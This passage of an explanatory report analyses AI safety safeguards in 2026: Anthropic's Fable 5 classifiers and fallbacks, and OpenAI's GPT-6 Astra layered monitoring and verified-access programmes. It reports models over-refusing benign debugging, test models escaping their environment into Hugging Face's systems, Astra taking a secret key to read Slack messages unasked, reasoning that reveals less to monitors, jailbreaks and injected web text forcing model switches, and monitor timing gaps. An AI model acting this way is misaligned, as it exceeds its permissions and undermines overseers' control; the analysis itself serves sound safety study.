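Leaving refused tasks out of a comparison can also change which model looks better. Tessl, which sells a coding agent, compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. But Tessl had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those had counted as zeros, Fable 5's average would have dropped to 90.3, probably below that of Opus 4.8.

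Another safeguard, data retention, led some testers not to run their usual tests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms. A hospital or law firm might object for the same reason. Data retention can improve security without slowing answers, but it reduces privacy and may rule the product out for some customers.

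### The suspension and the retrained classifier

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CyberScoop, jailbreaks reported by Amazon and another researcher had alarmed the administration, which reasoned that foreign adversaries could jailbreak the models too. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July, which was a far greater loss to users than any classifier had caused.

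Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By this account, the technique had worked only on requests in the safety margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, which makes the claim easier to check.

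Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, not variations on it or different attacks. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase.

*Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, by the AI evaluation company Mercor, gives an outside estimate of the effect. Mercor ran the same tests before and after the suspension and recorded the share of tasks the model completed on its first attempt.

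| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering: connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Software engineering: diagnosing faults in running systems | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| Professional services work by an agent | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The July version scored 54.8% on the software test overall, about ten points lower than in June. Its lead over Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3%, shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults, which involves debugging and log analysis. Anthropic classifies both as benign. The score for professional services hardly moved. This pattern fits a classifier that mistakes debugging for hacking, although other changes between the two runs could have contributed.

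If the reported technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, the new classifier prevented little harm and removed about half of Fable 5's advantage on this test. The classifier was easier to justify if it also helped persuade the government to lift the controls, because Fable 5 would otherwise have been unavailable.

Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for deciding how seriously to treat a jailbreak. The rating depends on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating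 because every scanner can find the flaw. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, that technique would also get the lowest rating unless reviewers raised it. A shared scale might have prevented the suspension, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's assessment.

### The August biology update

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable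 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic reported that the new classifier still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. Fewer fallbacks could result from a better classifier, a higher threshold or both. Since the old classifier blocked almost all biology, the new one could plausibly remove 85% of the flags without missing any more harmful requests, but it could also achieve the same reduction while missing many more. The update improved answer quality, but outsiders can't tell how much security, if any, Anthropic gave up for it.

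For a pharmacy assistant, the update would matter more than any other change to Fable 5. The antibiotic customer's question would probably have gone to Opus 4.8 in June, and by late August Fable 5 could probably have answered it. A question about a toxic dose might still fall back to Opus 4.8 because it resembles toxicology research.

### The current rules

The fallback rules now cover Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens to a flagged request in each category.

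| Category | What happens | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and drug design | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| A narrow set of frontier AI development tasks | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Outright block | Yes |

To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for blocked requests, but only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 10,000 tokens would cost $0.10, and 100,000 such attempts would cost $10,000. An honest user would hardly notice one mistaken charge, but a company that sent thousands of long biology documents might notice the accumulated charges.

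If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the user pays for the input and whatever Fable had already written, plus the Opus answer at Opus rates. Anthropic gives a credit for the cost of having Opus process the conversation again.

After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The original request remains in the conversation, so it can trigger the classifier again unless the user edits it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. API developers still have to set up fallback themselves.

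The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and its memory of earlier conversations. This helps them detect instructions hidden in outside material, but a user can also lose access to Fable because of something another person wrote. An attacker could put text about malware on a web page so that agents that read it switch to a weaker model. That would be much less damaging than a stolen password, but it would still reduce the quality of the agent's work.

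Anthropic also changed the cybersecurity limits and now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders had particularly wanted. It gave the model a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, yet it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This suggests that the classifier is more accurate, though Anthropic did not give false positive rates for the comparison.

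A less dangerous model needs fewer blocks. Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), and its cybersecurity requests fall back to another model less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says users can scan source code and write secure software with Opus 5, but attempts to generate exploits may still go to Opus 4.8. For a company that mainly wants help with ordinary programming, a slightly less capable model that seldom switches may be more useful than Fable 5.

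## The release of GPT-6 Astra and access for verified users

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and faced much the same problem as Anthropic had with Fable 5. Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model, while OpenAI relied more on refusals by the model itself, live monitoring of what it did, and checks on who was asking.

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it worked for 29 hours and produced an attack that took control of a web browser that lacked some of its usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official release.

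OpenAI planned for the risk that someone might use Astra to attack others and the risk that Astra might do damage nobody had asked for. An incident with other OpenAI models had already shown that the second was possible. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

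### The layers of protection

| Layer | What it examines | What a wrongly flagged user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The request | A refusal or a limited answer |
| Topic classifier, then a reasoning model | Messages in every conversation | A blocked answer |
| Activation classifiers | The model's internal numbers, in higher-risk uses | A pause in the text |
| Account limits | The account's behaviour over time | More refusals, or a suspension |
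| Misalignment monitor | An agent's reasoning and actions when it uses tools | A paused or ended task |

The second layer is a cascade of two models. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's rules decides whether to block the answer, so a harmless chemistry question is not refused automatically.

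The activation classifiers work like the probes described earlier. If one detects signs that Astra is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer. The system then either resumes the answer or ends it. This delays only suspicious answers, whereas holding back each chunk delays every answer. If the classifier paused one answer in 100 for three seconds, the average wait would rise by 0.03 seconds.

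OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary that the company can turn on for accounts it considers higher risk. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead to an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account.

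The stricter boundary hinders security specialists most, and they are among the people most likely to trigger it by mistake. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

A company that builds on Astra can make this tool more precise by attaching an identifier for each of its users. If one customer kept asking the pharmacy's assistant for exploit code, OpenAI could then restrict that customer instead of the whole pharmacy.

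### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

In OpenAI's test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other AI models had written the prompts to jailbreak GPT models, so neither figure reflects how often the models refuse prompts in ordinary use. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just memorised the attacks.

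When OpenAI tested the model without the other layers, 8.5% of the prompts still worked. If results were independent, an attacker with ten equally good prompts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Four outside red-teaming companies attacked the model and its safeguards together, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

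The 91.5% figure does not measure how the model responds to harmless requests, so a model that refuses too readily can still score well. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, refused 87.5% of the same prompts, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, including when requests are legitimate.

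OpenAI's tests across many topics found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than the previous model, but SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that it refused more in biology. SecureBio tested both models with safeguards, while OpenAI tested them without.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
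| Harmless requests refused (SecureBio) | 1% | 4.7% |
| Harmless requests refused (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 2.2% |

According to SecureBio's figures, Astra stops about 17 more of every 100 harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 4 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, the extra refusals would be worthwhile if answering a harmful request was at least 220 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Helping with a biological weapon easily meets that condition. However, SecureBio notes that the answers a model doesn't refuse vary considerably in how dangerous they are, so the real benefit could be smaller or larger than a count of refusals would indicate.

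### Interrupted work

The misalignment monitor checks for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by sending out sensitive data or deleting files. It runs alongside the agent, so it needn't slow ordinary tasks. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may finish before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, so the monitor may miss more of it.

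Before the release, OpenAI told users that its safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. It said the affected work could include long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The response to a flag from the misalignment monitor depends on the product.

| Where the agent runs | After a flag |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, in most cases | The task pauses, and the user can read the findings and may be able to continue |
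| ChatGPT on a phone, or any request with zero data retention | The task may end with no detailed explanation and no way to resume |
| Responses API, with a conversation that OpenAI can follow | The task stops and can't resume |
| Responses API, with separate requests | The developer can receive an alert, but the task continues |
| Chat Completions API | This monitor doesn't run |

The two APIs are different ways for a developer's software to call the model. OpenAI leaves out Chat Completions because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through that API. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that customers with this arrangement can't get a detailed account of what the monitor detected. The added privacy therefore prevents them from correcting a false alarm.

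Suppose the pharmacy uses Astra through the Responses API to merge duplicate customer records overnight. If the monitor wrongly flags the deletions as an unauthorised change, the job stops with only some records merged. OpenAI advises developers not to retry automatically and to have a person review the changes already made. The pharmacy would lose less work if it split the job into small, reversible batches.

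The user's review may not be a strong safeguard in ChatGPT and Codex, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Users may pay more attention to a rare pause with an explanation than to one of many permission prompts in a session, but OpenAI's account of the feature includes no test of this.

OpenAI acknowledges false alarms in its launch documents but does not say how common they are. The closest available figure comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on the work of OpenAI staff. The company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses, or 0.063%, as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a long project involved 50 such responses and the flags were independent, about 3% of projects would contain at least one flagged response.

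At least some of those flags were correct. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The public rate could be quite different, because customers do other kinds of work. OpenAI describes the public monitor's thresholds as "conservative", which in context suggests that the monitor flags readily. Still, the comparison with Sol shows how a better-behaved model can both improve safety and reduce interruptions, because the monitor has less to flag.

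GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. OpenAI's current help page describes pauses for "Astra models" and doesn't exempt the new version. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models do demanding work with fewer output tokens. Shorter tasks give a monitor fewer opportunities for false alarms, but a user would need both versions' interruption rates to know whether the difference is noticeable.

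### What the 20% computing cost covers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing that models use to produce text and actions. The company published it about two weeks before the public could use Astra.

At that time the monitoring covered research. It applied whenever Astra used tools, and whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or tests. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

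The 20% overhead applies to monitored research work, not to all of OpenAI's computing or to public use. If monitored work made up 40% of a company's inference, a 20% overhead on that work would add 8% to the total. OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors. When it released Astra, it extended similar monitoring to the public's use of tools, "with significant compute cost", but gave no percentage. The overhead for public use could be higher or lower than 20%, since the overhead in research varied substantially between kinds of work.

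Anthropic's most compute-efficient Constitutional Classifiers added only about 1% to computing, but they look for dangerous content on just a few subjects, while OpenAI's research monitor has to determine whether an agent's actions over a whole task were permitted. The monitor runs activation classifiers on every token and passes suspicious activity to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. The classifiers should use very little computing, so the investigators probably account for most of the 20%. If a full investigation used as much computing as the task itself, a 20% overhead would mean investigating about one task in five.

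In research, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes 12 hours to build, but too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. The public system can stop some conversations without waiting for staff.

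### Why identity helps

A pharmacy's security officer and a thief could both ask for a program that shows whether a flaw in the pharmacy's website is exploitable. Suppose 1% of such requests from unverified users are harmful, compared with 0.01% of those from verified security teams. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, then by the earlier formula the company should refuse requests whose chance of harm is above about 0.1%. It should therefore refuse the unverified users and help the verified teams. Verification adds information that the text of a request doesn't contain, so it can improve both security and answer quality.

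OpenAI's programme for verified users is Trusted Access for Cyber, which now operates as Daybreak. TestingCatalog reported that Trusted Access for Cyber was growing from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that Daybreak launched in May and later added two tiers, Blue and Red.

| | No special access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
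|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | – | Individuals and organisations | Businesses and other organisations |
| Intended work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Assessing flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
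| Specialised cyber models | No | No | Yes, some with separate approval |

Daybreak Blue settings make the models much more useful to defenders, who use working demonstrations of exploits to decide which flaws to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring such a demonstration with standard safeguards and 92% with Blue settings. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 5% to 90%. Under Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. The extra access has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of wider-ranging cyber work.

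However, those results for Astra don't currently apply to Blue users, because OpenAI keeps the model's standard safeguards in place for them and reduces refusals only for Red organisations. A Blue user who needs to demonstrate an exploit is therefore much better off with the older GPT-5.6 Sol than with Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research similarly serves vetted life-science organisations that need higher-risk biological answers. OpenAI still monitors use in both programmes and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic has two programmes, Cyber Verification and Life Sciences Verification.

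### What verification costs the user

Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue must be adults with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that verifies sign-ins. The required security settings turn off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Approval isn't guaranteed, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

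Verification can also fail people who qualify. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise approval. Its support staff can't override a denial or explain the checks behind it. A verification mistake can affect months of work, rather than the one answer affected by a false positive on a single request.

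Anthropic's Cyber Verification programme has similar drawbacks, according to a software engineer's account in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Applicants must supply an identity card or passport, give up any exemption from data retention, and wait several business days for a reply, which may be a rejection. The account is second-hand and angry, but these requirements would deter some legitimate users even if every application succeeded.

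Data retention is a particular problem for security teams because their conversations can contain lists of unfixed flaws, which an intruder would want to steal. Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention by default, though a customer can arrange it separately. Identity documents carry a different risk, which a company can reduce by deleting them soon after verifying the user.

### The objections

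The techtipsy engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but Anthropic's safeguards then stopped the work. Instead of applying for an exemption, he turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. GLM 5.3 demonstrated the flaw, helped fix it and confirmed that the fix worked. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a wrong block can drive a defender to another model without making anyone safer.

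Small organisations and independent researchers are the most exposed to this problem. They are less likely to have staff to handle applications, and individuals normally can't get Red access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepts that its limits will prevent some legitimate defensive work. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI also offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits along with Daybreak access. This funding helps utilities that can't afford the model, but it doesn't help researchers in excluded regions.

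Stolen accounts weaken the case for verification because a thief inherits the owner's permissions. Suppose 10,000 verified users each send 100 exploit requests a month, then a thief takes over one account and sends 2,000 in a month. About 0.2% of that month's requests would be harmful, twice the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example, so a single stolen account could make the programme do more harm than good. This risk justifies the physical keys, which a criminal can't steal by tricking someone into revealing a password. It also justifies continued monitoring, since an account that suddenly sends 20 times its usual traffic should be easy to notice.

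The techtipsy engineer's main objection is that criminals don't need approval, because they can use models without safeguards. If a freely available model can find the same simple flaw as Astra, restricting Astra does little to stop attackers and still slows defenders. The argument is much weaker for new attacks on well-protected systems, as long as no model without safeguards can match Astra at building such attacks. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that without safeguards these abilities "could also make attackers more effective".

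There is therefore a strong case for verifying users who want to develop new exploits, but a weak one for verifying those who want one-line fixes to their company's own code. AI companies could let everyone do the routine work and ask for proof of identity only where their model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. They would have to revisit that boundary often, because restrictions provide less security as open-weight models improve, while defenders still face the same wait and paperwork.
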